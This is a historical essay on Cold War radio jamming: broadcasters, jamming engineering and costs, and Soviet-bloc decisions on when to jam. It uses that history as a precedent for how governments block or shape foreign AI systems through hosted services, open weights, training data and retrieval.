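# Cold War Radio Jamming as a Precedent for How States Contest AI-Generated Information Across Borders

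## Background: broadcasting across borders and AI across borders

In international radio broadcasting, a station in one country aims its programmes at listeners in another. Governments took this up in the 1920s and 1930s, used it heavily in the Second World War and continued it into the Cold War. During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and West Germany broadcast into the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union broadcast to most of the world. From 1948 to 1988, the Soviet Union and its allies jammed many of the Western stations by transmitting noise, speech or music on the same frequencies so that listeners could not follow the broadcasts.

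Western governments and the Soviet government disagreed about the principle behind jamming. Western governments defended the free flow of information, which meant that people may receive information from any country without their government's permission, while the Soviet government defended information sovereignty, which meant that a state may decide which foreign information enters its territory. Browne (1982), in the scholarly history *International Radio Broadcasting*, treated these as the two rival ideas of the postwar period and thought that sovereignty was winning more adherents.

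A similar dispute has arisen over artificial intelligence. People in one country ask questions of AI systems built by companies in another, and the answers can reflect the news, opinions and omissions of the country where the system was built. Some governments block or license foreign systems, and some withhold their own from users abroad. Cold War radio is an obvious comparison because the contest lasted forty years and left behind engineering files, party archives and listener surveys.

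### The stations and who paid for them

The Voice of America (VOA), the United States government's station, went on the air in February 1942 and moved from the State Department to the new US Information Agency in 1953, according to the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the report of a 2004 conference of historians, broadcasters and former Communist officials. Congress funded it. The BBC's External Services, begun in 1932, were also publicly funded. Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, lists two annual grants administered by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, one for broadcasting and one for monitoring foreign stations. Even so, BBC policy was to avoid appearing to follow any government's line, including Britain's, and this caused repeated fights with the authorities.

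West Germany's Deutsche Welle ("German wave") started on 3 May 1953, broadcasting on shortwave and only in German. Deutsche Welle credits the federal government with creating it, but Browne describes a contest that the broadcasters of the individual German states won, and writes that the federal parliament began paying only after a 1960 law. Browne is probably right, since *Director General Otto Wesemann*, a page in Deutsche Welle's own chronicle, dates the station's departure from the association of public broadcasters to 1960. Deutsche Welle added services in Russian, Polish and Czech in 1962.

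Each of these three national stations presented its own country, and that country's view of the world, to foreigners. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty were instead surrogate broadcasters, foreign-funded stations that cover the audience's own country as a free domestic station would. Radio Free Europe first broadcast on 4 July 1950 and served Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Radio Liberty began broadcasting to the Soviet Union on 1 March 1953. *A U.S. Media Strategy for the 2020s* (2020), an essay by a former executive director of the federal board that later oversaw both stations, compares them to the local media that the region would have had under the rule of law. By the early 1970s Radio Free Europe was on the air about 20 hours a day to Czechoslovakia and 19 to Poland and Hungary, with religion, sport and music alongside the news. Radio Liberty's announcers spoke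 of "our country" to listeners who had mostly never left the Soviet Union.

The two surrogate stations, Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, formally belonged to private American corporations, but the Central Intelligence Agency supplied most of their money until 1971. GAO's *U.S. Government Monies Provided To Radio Free Europe And Radio Liberty* (1972) reports that the parent bodies had received $532.6 million by the end of June 1971, $482.1 million of it from the government. Public fund-raising brought in about $46 million, while $16.5 million of the government's contribution paid the running costs of the organization that raised it. Congress funded the stations openly after 1971, and they merged in 1976.

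A private legal form did make some difference to what stations broadcast. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Information Agency put a senior officer in VOA's newsroom to clear all copy on Cuba, and the Nixon administration later pressed VOA not to broadcast excerpts from Solzhenitsyn's *Gulag Archipelago*. Radio Free Europe's five national services had no central script, and managers usually checked political programmes only after they had aired. American Diplomacy's *Interweaving of Public Diplomacy and U.S. International Broadcasting* (2011) describes the surrogates as both more independent and more confrontational than VOA. Browne cites a rough measure of tone from a 1974 content analysis by James Oliver, who scored how four stations' Russian programmes treated official Soviet life, with lower scores being more hostile. Radio Liberty scored −2.43, Deutsche Welle −1.87, the BBC −1.35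 and VOA −0.68. Tone did not depend only on whether a station was national or a surrogate, since Deutsche Welle was closer to Radio Liberty than to VOA.

The Soviet side had Radio Moscow, which opened in October 1929. It was run by the state broadcasting committee, which sat under the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. The committee's chairman also reported to the party leadership on rival broadcasters. One such report, *Gosteleradio Memo to CPSU Central Committee* (Mesyatsev, 1967), discussed them under the heading of "ideological subversion". Radio Moscow's translators worked from centrally prepared texts and, for many years, could change very little. News of a leader's illness might wait for days or never appear.

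The Soviet Union became the largest international broadcaster by hours on the air. In 1947 the BBC broadcast twice as many hours a week as the Soviet Union (622 against 306), but Hansard's *BBC Overseas Broadcasts* shows the BBC slightly behind by 1954, with the Soviet satellite states adding another 710 hours. For 1980, Hansard's *BBC External Services* gives the Soviet Union 2,094 hours a week in 82 languages, the United States 1,901 in 47, West Germany 804 in 39 and Britain 719 in 39. These figures don't measure audiences, and Browne notes that few people in the industrial democracies listened to foreign radio, which is probably one reason the jamming was mostly one-sided.

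### Why shortwave crosses borders

Most broadcast frequencies are poorly suited to reaching listeners in other countries. An FM signal travels in a straight line and rarely gets further than 75 miles (120 km), and medium wave, the ordinary AM band, covers a few hundred miles by day. Shortwave signals, at roughly 3 to 30 megahertz, travel much further because the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, bends them back to earth, often thousands of kilometres from the transmitter. A programme sent from the Spanish coast could reach Moscow after a reflection high above Wrocław, in Poland. The broadcaster can therefore stay well beyond the reach of the government that objects, although it may need another country to host it. In the early 1970s Radio Liberty was paying $285,000 a year to operate in Spain. Shortwave reception is rough, with fading and overlapping stations,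 but the Soviet Union could hardly do without shortwave sets because it relied on the same frequencies to reach its own remote regions.

Jamming leaves the incoming broadcast intact but adds a second signal on the same frequency. An ordinary receiver selects stations by frequency, so it plays both signals at once, and if the jamming is strong enough, the words become impossible to follow. Skywave jamming uses distant high-power transmitters, whose signals travel via the upper atmosphere, as the programme's own signal does. Groundwave jamming uses low-power local transmitters that cover a city and its surroundings. With either method, the result depends on the relative strength of the two signals at a particular place and hour, so the same programme could be drowned out in one town and audible in another.

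Governments also controlled receivers and restricted what people could listen to. Nazi Germany sold a cheap receiver that could tune to only one or two German stations. The Soviet Union wired loudspeakers in homes to a central receiving point, which saved money and kept foreign stations out. Some states made it a crime to listen to certain foreign broadcasts or to discuss them with others. Governments could also complain through diplomatic channels, which Browne observes sometimes worked because foreign ministries tended to outrank broadcasters.

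### Four routes for an AI system

A language model is an AI system that writes answers to users' requests. It is trained on large amounts of text, called training data, which typically includes a great many public web pages. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in that text. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on ratings of its answers, partly to make it useful and partly to shape its refusals, the cases in which it declines to answer or help, either outright or by deflecting. The finished model is a large file of numbers, so an official cannot delete an article from it, even though the model may repeat the article's claims.

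Information can cross a border through such a system in four ways, and a single answer may draw on several of them.

The most familiar way for AI to cross a border is as a service hosted abroad. The user's question travels over the internet to the developer's data centre, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. The user's government can order internet providers to block the service, order app stores to drop it, or require the company to hold a licence. The company or its home government can also block users who connect from a given country. The receiving state cannot cut off shortwave in any of these ways, which is why broadcasters still keep it in reserve. Index on Censorship, a free-expression organization, reports that in early 2026 the BBC responded to an internet blackout in Iran with a half-hour Persian programme every evening on shortwave and medium wave.

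Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers, on a laptop if the model is small or on rented machines if it is large. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads. The developer's government can restrict publication, and the receiving government can block the sites that distribute the file. Once someone has downloaded the model, there is no foreign connection left to cut, and people can copy the file like any other. A government can still regulate domestic companies that build products on the model, and most of their customers may use the model only through those products.

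Foreign text also travels inside the model, as training data. When a state media outlet, one that a government owns or editorially controls, puts an article on the open web, a developer in another country may collect it along with billions of other pages. Months later, the model's answers may repeat the article's claims without naming a source. This can happen even in a model built at home by people who have never heard of the outlet. A government has no border at which to stop this text, but it can set rules for the developer's choice of training text, or test the finished model and make release depend on the answers. It can also use this route to reach other countries, by publishing large amounts of free text for their developers to collect.

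In retrieval, an AI system searches the web when a user asks a question and adds text from the pages it finds to the question. The model then writes an answer from the combined text. A government can intervene in retrieval by influencing which pages the system uses. Ordinary website blocking may not keep a site's pages out of the answers, because a hosted service usually fetches pages through the developer's servers, which may be in a country where the site is open. A reader whose internet provider blocks a foreign news site could then still read an AI summary of its reporting. To prevent that, the government has to deal with the developer or with the search company that supplies the pages.

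Radio also reached audiences indirectly. According to Browne, the BBC had arrangements for direct rebroadcast in some three dozen countries around 1980 and supplied recordings to stations in more than 100. Some stations probably reached more people through monitoring services, the offices that transcribe foreign broadcasts, than through their own signal. The one drawback Browne saw in these routes was that the broadcaster handed control of the material to somebody else. A developer who publishes model weights also gives up control, as does a news outlet whose pages end up in training data or retrieval.

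### What a comparison needs

A precedent helps only where the two cases share the features that produced the outcome. For instance, if jamming fell short because it cost more than broadcasting, that lesson applies to AI only where blocking it costs more than supplying it. Radio may also be a good precedent for downloaded weights but a poor one for hosted services, or the reverse. Four features of the radio contest probably affected its outcome.

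One comparison is between the cost of sending information and the cost of blocking it. The Hoover Institution report concludes that the Communist governments spent more on jamming than the West did on broadcasting. For AI, the costs have to be calculated separately for orders to internet providers, searches for copies of a file, and programmes that test models before release.

Broadcasting and AI also differ in who controls the content. A station's editors decided what it transmitted, and a jamming government could drown out their words but not change them. Everyone on a frequency heard the same programme, so a hostile government could transcribe it and prepare a reply. Several parties shape an AI answer: whoever wrote the training text, the developer who shaped the refusals, the company that runs the service, and the outlet whose page the system fetched. Two users may get different answers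 to the same question.

Hosted AI services also make users easier to trace than radio did. A radio receiver sends nothing back to the station. Soviet law did not forbid listening, though it punished people who passed on what they had heard. The main danger of discovery came from people nearby, because some jamming made a repetitive sound that a neighbour or a policeman could recognize through a wall. A hosted AI service, by contrast, receives every question together with a network address and often an account name. A model that runs on the user's own computer need not send any data elsewhere.

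Finally, it matters whether the sender wants to reach the audience. Western broadcasters mostly did, and they responded to jamming by adding transmitters and frequencies. In 1975, however, Deutsche Welle's director tried to halt its Amharic broadcasts after the Ethiopian government took some news items as criticism and an anonymous note threatened the children at the German school in Addis Ababa. An AI company may want foreign customers but stay out of a country whose rules it dislikes, or its own government may forbid it to sell there. In either case, people in that country lose access without their own state blocking it.

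## Engineering records: how jamming worked and what it cost

Engineers and officials on both sides of Cold War jamming left fairly good records of how the equipment worked and where it fell short, but much thinner records of what it cost. Jamming is usually said to have cost more than the broadcasts and failed anyway, but most of the well-known cost figures are estimates from Western broadcasters, newspapers and campaigners.

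### A shift at the control post

Jamming required a transmitter site and a listening station, called a control and correction post, several kilometres away. The distance presumably kept the transmitters from swamping the post's receivers. Pleikys (2006) describes the post's routine in *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union*. An operator, usually a woman, scanned the shortwave bands, found a target station and judged how audible it was. If she decided to jam it, she telephoned the transmitter site on a dedicated line and told the technicians which transmitter to tune to which frequency. Sometimes operators at the post switched the transmitter on by remote control. The operator logged the frequency, time, station, language and audibility, and kept listening in case the foreign station changed frequency.

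*Noise Wars* (Georgiev, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that draws on Bulgarian state archives, quotes Bulgaria's 1975 instructions for jamming. Under these instructions, control-post staff kept a diary of which transmitter they had used, for how long, how well it had jammed the target and what had broken down. A dispatch centre drew up the timetable and recorded who was to blame for each failure. The instructions warned that a mistake over a frequency could mean jamming the wrong station.

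A 1964 CIA report on Romania, which Georgiev also quotes, describes what listeners heard as jamming began. The foreign programme usually got through most of its opening announcement. Then the jammer's carrier, a radio wave with no sound on it, came on as a technician tuned it to the programme's frequency, followed by noise and a call sign in Morse code. Soviet jamming stations sent their call signs twice a minute. Operators also had to grade the jamming from other cities, so they probably needed the call signs to tell one jammer from another.

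The logs are not entirely trustworthy. In 1975 the émigré journal *Posev* published an account by someone who worked at a Soviet city's jamming centre. If scheduled jamming did not happen, Moscow could call it a "technical stoppage" and somebody might lose their job, so shift leaders reported that they had jammed the programme whether they had or not. Officials who relied on these reports would have thought the network worked better than it did.

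Equipment was another weak point. In 1975, a supervisor at the Kaunas station in Lithuania complained in a staff newspaper about the roof and a constant shortage of filaments, cable and measuring devices. Some transmitters had reportedly run for 20 years without a major overhaul.

### What the jammers transmitted

The Soviet Union used electronic noise across a wide band of frequencies against the stations it disliked most, including Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty. In August 1964 it began jamming others, such as VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, with a distorted version of Mayak, its round-the-clock domestic programme. Radio Free Europe's staff noticed the change on their Polish frequencies and believed Moscow had made it to reduce complaints from abroad. According to Lehtoranta's *Jamming, or deliberate interference against radio broadcasting stations*, Pleikys thought Mayak did not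 always work as well as noise. The article is based partly on Lehtoranta's own listening logs.

In 1976 Soviet engineers added a jamming signal made from recordings of a male and a female announcer. Because it matched the timbre of the human voice, the words underneath were hard to pick out. From 1971 to 1980, jammers played light instrumental music over Radio Free Europe's Polish programmes. East Germany broadcast its domestic programmes a few hundred hertz away from the frequencies of RIAS, the American station in Berlin. This offset produced a whistle in the receiver. Czechoslovakia used a carrier that swung back and forth across the target frequency.

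Jamming also disrupted broadcasts it was not aimed at. Jonas Čepas, a veteran of Lithuania's frequency inspectorate, told Pleikys that the shortwave jammers interfered with domestic radio and television, and even with tape recorders and record players. A study in April 1988 found more than a third of the shortwave broadcasting bands between 6 and 21 megahertz practically unusable in Helsinki, which was not a target. The published cost estimates do not appear to include this damage.

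### Local and distant jammers

Soviet groundwave stations typically had 10 to 20 transmitters of 1 to 20 kilowatts each, and their signals faded after about 30 kilometres. They made up for their low power by being close to their listeners. *Russian Jamming* (1959), an article in the American hobby magazine Popular Electronics, estimated that a jammer of 10 to 15 kilowatts could blot out a medium-wave station of 150 to 250 kilowatts over a single city. A jammer that was too weak was counterproductive, because it drew attention to the forbidden station.

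Pleikys reports that skywave jamming transmitters each used 50 to 500 kilowatts and worked at distances of 500 to 3,000 kilometres. The 500-kilowatt figure is uncertain because Natalia Krestyaninova, who ran the Soviet jamming department for more than 25 years, later recalled that no jamming transmitter exceeded 120 kilowatts.

Skywave signals skip the ground near the transmitter, so a small country can't use them to jam broadcasts to its own territory and needs a partner country at the right distance. As early as September 1951, Zharov wrote to the Soviet communications minister about setting up "radio protection" for Poland and other East European countries (*Report of the Chief of the main Directorate of Radio Communications*, 1951). Gusztáv Gogolyák, who ran Hungary's jamming, told an interviewer in 1996 that Hungary could have done the jamming alone only with a one-kilowatt transmitter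 on every roof.

Soviet bloc allies jammed broadcasts for one another. In the 1970s, Bulgaria's eight most powerful jamming transmitters, of 80 kilowatts each, covered only Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had paid to install them. In 1974, Bulgarian engineers asked for 30 new 100-kilowatt transmitters at three sites in the Soviet Union, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 kilometres from Bulgaria.

### How broadcasters got through

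The simplest way to counter jamming was to transmit with more power. According to the *Report to Hungarian Politburo on Jamming of Western Radio* (1963), VOA had 85 transmitters with a combined 2,000 kilowatts in 1959 and 99 with 9,000 kilowatts in 1962. The average power per transmitter rose from about 24 kilowatts to about 91. In 1982, Radio Free Europe's engineers proposed replacing their 100-kilowatt transmitters with 250- and 500-kilowatt ones.

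Broadcasters also sent the same programme on many frequencies at once, so jammers had to cover them all. *British surveillance of postwar Soviet radio jamming* (2024) recounts from the BBC's archives that in June 1949 the BBC cancelled its scattered Russian broadcasts and put all its available transmitters on synchronized Russian bulletins. Radio Liberty told listeners in the late 1970s that it sometimes aimed 17 transmitters, with a combined power of about 2,000 kilowatts, at a single area. By 1980 VOA was using as many as ten wavelengths at a time, and Soviet listeners often found one or two clear when the rest were useless, according to *Russian jamming fails to block radio* (1980), an agency dispatch from Moscow in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The jammers also had many stations to deal with, and in *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations*,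 Sinchenko (1982) counted 37 "anti-Soviet" stations on the air in Soviet Ukraine alone.

Changing frequency worked less reliably. Radio Beijing used to shift its frequency slightly during a broadcast, leaving the jammers transmitting on the old one. Popular Electronics described frequency changes as usually impractical, because Soviet monitors retuned quickly and listeners also lost the station. Radio Beijing sometimes played its Russian programmes backwards too, and the jammers did not block them. Monitors in Moscow taped these programmes and played them in reverse to make transcripts for the KGB.

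Some Western engineers hoped to avoid jamming by broadcasting on or near a Soviet station's frequency, on the theory that Moscow would not jam its own programmes. BBC monitors saw this fail in 1949, when American transmitters in Munich used frequencies that Moscow was also using. The Soviets jammed them as soon as they could, regardless of the effect on their own listeners.

One method, twilight immunity, relied on how the ionosphere changes at sunset. Sunlight keeps the ionosphere electrically charged, and after dark the ionosphere loses much of its ability to bend higher frequencies back to Earth. Every radio path therefore has a maximum usable frequency at a given moment, above which the signal passes through the ionosphere into space. For a single bounce, that maximum depends on the state of the ionosphere about halfway along the path.

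The broadcast from the Spanish coast to Moscow turns back towards the ground above Wrocław, at 17 degrees east. The signal from a jammer near Omsk, some 2,200 kilometres east of Moscow, turns back at about 55 degrees east. Because the earth rotates 15 degrees an hour, around the equinox night reaches the jammer's turning point about two and a half hours before it reaches Wrocław. If the maximum usable frequency during those hours is 17 megahertz on the western path and 12 on the eastern one, a programme at 15 megahertz reaches Moscow. A jamming signal at 15 megahertz would escape into space, and one at 12 would be on the wrong frequency to block the programme.

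Twilight immunity had two limits. Groundwave jammers did not rely on the ionosphere, so they still covered city centres. The immunity also applied only when the jammer was east of its target, which may be one reason Soviet engineers wanted transmitters in Bulgaria.

Evidence from the jamming side fits this account only partly. Hungarian officials in 1963 rated the jamming of Western programmes 30% effective from 5:00 to 9:00, 80% effective from 9:00 to 15:00, and 10% effective from 15:00 to 1:00. A Czech listener in RFE/RL's *How Listeners Thwarted Radio Jamming In Czechoslovakia* remembered hearing Radio Free Europe in the evenings on the 13, 16 and 19 metre bands, which are among the higher shortwave frequencies. The distant jammers were to the east, near Smolensk and Kaliningrad. Twilight would explain why jamming was weak in the early evening, but not why it was weak in the morning, when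 the sun reaches the eastern path first, or why it stayed weak until 1:00. Gogolyák blamed a shortage of Soviet transmitters for Hungary, since the same ones were also working for the Poles, the Czechs and the Bulgarians.

### Coverage in 1959 and 1986

Between 8 and 15 April 1959, KGB officers checked the jamming by listening in 13 large cities and their suburbs, and in 21 other towns. They compared what they heard by station, frequency and hour. According to the KGB's *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959), people could hear VOA in most of the places checked because the jamming was poor.

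In the suburbs of Kiev, the jamming of VOA's Russian programme was unsatisfactory on eight frequencies between 5:30 and 6:00. The BBC came through there on 11 frequencies between 6:45 and 7:15, and on seven in the suburbs of Leningrad. In Nizhny Tagil, an industrial city in the Urals, VOA came through on eight frequencies after one in the morning. Radio Liberty was much harder to hear, except in the Soviet Far East, where its relay on Taiwan came in freely at about 15 and 18 megahertz. In the suburbs of Moscow, Minsk, Kiev and Tbilisi, officers heard it on only one or two frequencies, for 10 to 30 minutes at a time.

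Some of these gaps may have been deliberate, since Soviet operators at times jammed only selected programmes. Lehtoranta's logs show such selective jamming from 16 April 1959, the day after the KGB finished its checks. It may have begun earlier, but the KGB treated the gaps as failures, and it had little reason to overstate the performance of a network that belonged to the communications ministry. A week of spot checks can't show how the network performed over a year, but the Central Committee had reached much the same view by the late 1950s. According to the historian Stephen Lovell, whom Georgiev quotes, it calculated that the jammers had three times the power of the foreign stations and were effective only in the centres of Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and Riga.

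*Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* gives the best summary of the later network. Ligachev and Chebrikov (1986), who belonged to the Soviet Union's top leadership, counted 13 long-range and 81 local jamming centres, with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts. The long-range centres covered about 30% of Soviet territory. Each local centre covered a city and its surroundings for up to 30 kilometres, beyond which jamming quality "falls off sharply". The two systems reached, "with varying effectiveness", areas where about 100 to 130 million people lived.

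The well-protected area around the local centres made up at most about 1% of Soviet territory. A circle with a radius of 30 kilometres has an area of about 2,827 square kilometres, so 81 of them would cover about 229,000 of the country's roughly 22.4 million square kilometres. The actual area may have been smaller, because 30 kilometres was the upper limit and neighbouring circles may have overlapped. But the circles contained the big cities, and together with the long-range zone they covered between 36% and 46% of a population of about 280 million.

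Zef Nisan, an electronics engineer who had emigrated from Leningrad, told Radio Liberty in 1979 that reception was good from about 50 kilometres outside a city. People from Moscow and Leningrad could therefore listen almost undisturbed at their summer cottages. He also said the jammers worked at full strength mainly from the end of the working day until midnight.

Ligachev and Chebrikov had a reason to stress how thinly the network was stretched, since they were proposing to move equipment from some targets to others. But the KGB had found the same pattern 27 years earlier, with jamming strongest in city centres and weak in the suburbs and small towns. The number of transmitters had not changed this, because a groundwave signal faded as quickly in 1986 as it had in 1959.

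The number of transmitters is less clear. The figure given at the Hoover Institution conference was some 3,000, against about 150 on the Western side. Lehtoranta gives an estimate of 2,500 to 3,000 for the 1980s, with at least 5,000 staff. Pleikys writes that at least 1,600 went silent at the end of 1988 in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. His lower figure fits the 1986 memorandum better, since 81 local centres with 10 to 20 transmitters each, plus just over 100 long-range transmitters, would make roughly 900 to 1,700 for the Soviet Union. Counting transmitters exaggerates the imbalance, because most of the jammers were small and the Western transmitters were large.

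### What jamming cost

Few cost figures come from the governments that paid for jamming, and the clearest is Hungarian. Hungary and the Soviet Union jammed for each other for nearly the same number of hours, but Hungary paid more in rent because the Soviet transmitters were more powerful. In the 1963 report to the Politburo, which Georgiev quotes, officials calculated that 20 million forints a year went to the "benefit of the USSR". The jamming Hungary got in return was 10% effective in the evening, when people were at home. The officials concluded that complete jamming was impossible. Politburo members also discussed using the transmitters for Hungary's own foreign broadcasts, which they could not carry while they were jamming.

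Bulgaria's contracts set a charge per kilowatt-hour for Soviet jamming and converted the debt into rubles, but Georgiev gives no total. The Economist's *Radio jamming eases* (1988) reports that Poland also paid for jamming from Soviet territory after imposing martial law in 1981, but does not give the amount. Ligachev and Chebrikov wrote only that good jamming over the whole country would take "considerable material resources".

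A more striking but much less reliable Polish figure comes from Popular Electronics. It reported in 1959 that Poland, after it stopped jamming a few years earlier, had announced that it had spent over $100 on jamming for every dollar VOA spent producing its Polish programmes. The magazine names no official, document or date. The comparison also leaves out VOA's transmission costs, which would make its total far higher. Popular Electronics put the cost of all Communist jamming at over $100 million, again without giving a source or saying whether this covered one year or several.

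Later estimates vary widely. In 1980 the BBC put the running costs of Soviet jamming at $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Jamming Elsewhere* cited unnamed "British experts" for a figure of $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts. The Heritage Foundation's *Losing the War of Ideas in Eastern Europe* gave a range of $750 million to $1.2 billion while urging Congress not to cut the American stations' budgets. The highest figure is nearly eight times the BBC's, a difference far too large for inflation to explain. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Heritage Foundation showed how the higher numbers were calculated.

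A rough calculation from the engineering figures favours the BBC's estimate of $155 million. If the 40,000 kilowatts of 1986 was transmitted power, and the equipment drew twice that from the grid day and night, it would have used about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing $35 million at five US cents each. Five thousand staff at $20,000 a year, a generous figure for Soviet wages, would add $100 million, for a total of $135 million. To reach $1.2 billion, the Soviet Union would have had to spend another billion dollars a year on buildings and new transmitters, which is hard to believe of a network with 20-year-old equipment and leaking roofs. The staff figure is only a minimum and the prices are guesses, so the close match with the BBC's estimate is partly luck, but an error of almost tenfold seems unlikely.

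Whether jamming cost more than broadcasting depends on which broadcasts one counts. The BBC said that the Soviet Union spent more on jamming in a week than the BBC spent on its Russian service in a year. That may well be true, but it compares the cost of jamming many stations with the cost of one station's Russian service. The Economist was more careful and wrote that jamming costs "at least as much" as transmitting. If jamming cost $1.2 billion, the Soviet Union clearly outspent the broadcasters. If it cost around $150 million, the answer depends on whether the Western total includes all the stations, their newsrooms and their transmitters. The Hoover Institution report's conclusion that the Communist governments spent more is therefore plausible but unproven, and AIB (2020), a history note from an association of international broadcasters, was right to call it a "theory".

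Jamming also forced the broadcasters to spend more. In 1949 the US Congress approved $675,275 for technical responses to the new Soviet jamming. A medium-wave transmitter near Munich cost a further $775,204, and the Soviet side jammed its programmes soon after it opened. Later projects were much larger, including six 500-kilowatt transmitters in Portugal and a plan for 16 more in Israel that local protests stopped. A simple comparison of broadcasting and jamming budgets therefore does not show that some of the West's broadcasting spending was a cost of jamming.

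The physical evidence that jamming took more resources than broadcasting is better than the financial evidence. One powerful shortwave transmitter could reach a large part of the Soviet Union, while the jammers needed a separate station in every city they wanted to cover properly and an available transmitter for every frequency in use. The expense came from distance and geography, which matter much less when a government orders internet providers to block an AI service hosted abroad.

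No full Soviet account of what jamming cost appears to have been published. The guide to 51 sets of translated archive documents in the Wilson Center's *Cold War Broadcasting* lists no Soviet budget for jamming, though it says thousands of related documents doubtless remain in the archives, especially in Russia. According to Lehtoranta, a paper mill reportedly shredded at least a lorryload of the Lithuanian communications ministry's jamming files before Pleikys could get to them.

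## Political archives: when states jammed and when they stopped

Engineers reported on how well jamming worked, but party leaders decided which stations to jam and when. They jammed VOA and the BBC in some years but not others, usually depending on relations with the West or on unrest inside the Soviet bloc. They kept jamming Radio Liberty until November 1988. Historians can use party, KGB and American government files to reconstruct the reasons for some of these decisions and correct a few wrong dates in later accounts.

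### Forty years of starts and stops

The Soviet Union jammed Romanian radio in 1931 and Vatican Radio's Lithuanian programmes in 1940. According to Pleikys, it began large-scale jamming in February 1948, targeting the Russian programmes of VOA and the BBC. Jamming of broadcasts to Poland began in 1950 and worked poorly, so in 1951 Stalin ordered a large expansion. The historian Paweł Machcewicz told the Hoover Institution conference that Stalin did this without consulting the Polish authorities. Jamming of Radio Liberty began on 23 March 1953, about three weeks after its first broadcast, according to Pleikys, whom Lipien quotes in *Jamming Was a Sign of Effectiveness of Western Broadcasts*.

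Poland was the first country in the Soviet bloc to stop jamming. Protesters burned jamming equipment during the Poznań riots of June 1956, and a Radio Free Europe document of 17 August recorded a decision to stop. The Polish government officially dates the end of jamming to 24 November, by which time Władysław Gomułka had taken over the party and begun to loosen controls. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia kept jamming Radio Free Europe's Polish programmes, but reception improved greatly once the jammers inside Poland stopped.

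The Soviet Union treated its main Russian-language targets as follows.

| Period | VOA and BBC | Radio Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| February 1948 to spring 1956 | Jammed | Jammed from March 1953 |
| Spring to autumn 1956 | Free for about six months | Jammed |
| Autumn 1956 to September 1959 | Jammed | Jammed |
| September 1959 to June 1963 | Jammed selectively at first (BBC from March 1960) | Jammed |
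| June 1963 to August 1968 | Free | Jammed |
| August 1968 to August or September 1973 | Jammed | Jammed |
| 1973 to 20 August 1980 | Free | Jammed |
| 20 August 1980 to 1987 | Jammed | Jammed |
| 1987 to 29 November 1988 | Free | Jammed |

Accounts disagree about when Soviet jamming resumed. The Hoover Institution report says 1981, when Poland declared martial law, which is more than a year too late. In *Memorandum From Stephen Larrabee of the National Security Council Staff*, Larrabee told the White House on 20 August 1980 that the Soviets had begun jamming VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle that morning. Pleikys gives the right day but also links it to martial law, which came in December 1981. The confusion is understandable, because martial law did bring heavy Soviet jamming of Radio Free Europe's Polish frequencies. The station's staff noticed that jamming of their Czechoslovak programmes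 fell sharply at the same time, and concluded that the Soviets had switched transmitters from the Czechoslovak broadcasts to the Polish ones.

Soviet jamming almost certainly ended on 29 November 1988, though accounts of the date also differ. George Woodard, a former engineering director of the merged Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, told the Hoover conference that operators had called him at home with the news on the night of 21 November. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture* reported an American announcement on a Wednesday that jamming had ended the night before. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* also reported that monitors in Western Europe detected the change on the Tuesday, which was 29 November, the date Pleikys gives. These reports from that week are better evidence than Woodard's memory 16 years later. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria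 jammed Radio Free Europe for a few more weeks.

The long resumptions of jamming in 1968 and 1980 both came when a neighbouring Communist country was in turmoil. Larrabee thought Moscow feared how news of the Polish unrest would affect the Soviet population. He noted that the Soviets had also begun jamming VOA's Ukrainian service, and that Ukraine borders Poland and had a strong nationalism. He expected the jamming to last well beyond the unrest, and it went on for more than six years. Henry Kissinger had made a similar point to President Nixon in the summer of 1969, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He thought the jamming of VOA had probably outlived its usefulness even to the Soviets, but that officials would find it hard to stop without an order from the very top. Both men were inferring Soviet motives from outside.

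Romania and Hungary stopped jamming for their own reasons. Romania stopped in 1963 to show the West that it was moving away from Moscow, according to Mircea Răceanu, a former Romanian diplomat. Hungary's Politburo considered concentrating its jammers on Radio Free Europe or giving up jamming altogether, and the party leader, János Kádár, ended it in January 1964 after consulting other Communist governments. According to the Wilson Center, the Hungarians assumed they might use the end of jamming to bargain for softer Western broadcasts.

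Czechoslovakia stopped most of its jamming on 8 May 1968, during the Prague Spring. RFE/RL says that resuming it was one of the occupying army's first steps after the August invasion, but its own monitors' records, quoted by Pleikys, suggest a slower return. For several days the jamming networks seemed disorganized and some lower frequencies were clear. The call sign of one of the old Czechoslovak jammers did not return until 25 November.

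### Why Moscow spared some stations

In September 1959, the month of Khrushchev's visit to the United States, the Soviet Union switched from jamming all of VOA's output to jamming only items it considered anti-Soviet or slanderous. It did the same for the BBC in March 1960. L. Ilychev, a propaganda chief on the party's Central Committee, described the results that July in a report now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960).

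In the first months, operators jammed only 3% to 5% of VOA's programming, and Ilychev found its tone benevolent, "even ingratiating". They jammed 25% to 30% in March and April 1960, 75% to 95% in May, and 40% to 60% by the summer. They jammed 5% to 20% of the BBC's programming. Ilychev attributed the increase to a growing amount of anti-Soviet material on VOA. But the Soviet Union also shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and the operators may have become less tolerant. The percentages alone don't show how much of the increase came from changes in the broadcasts and how much from stricter censorship.

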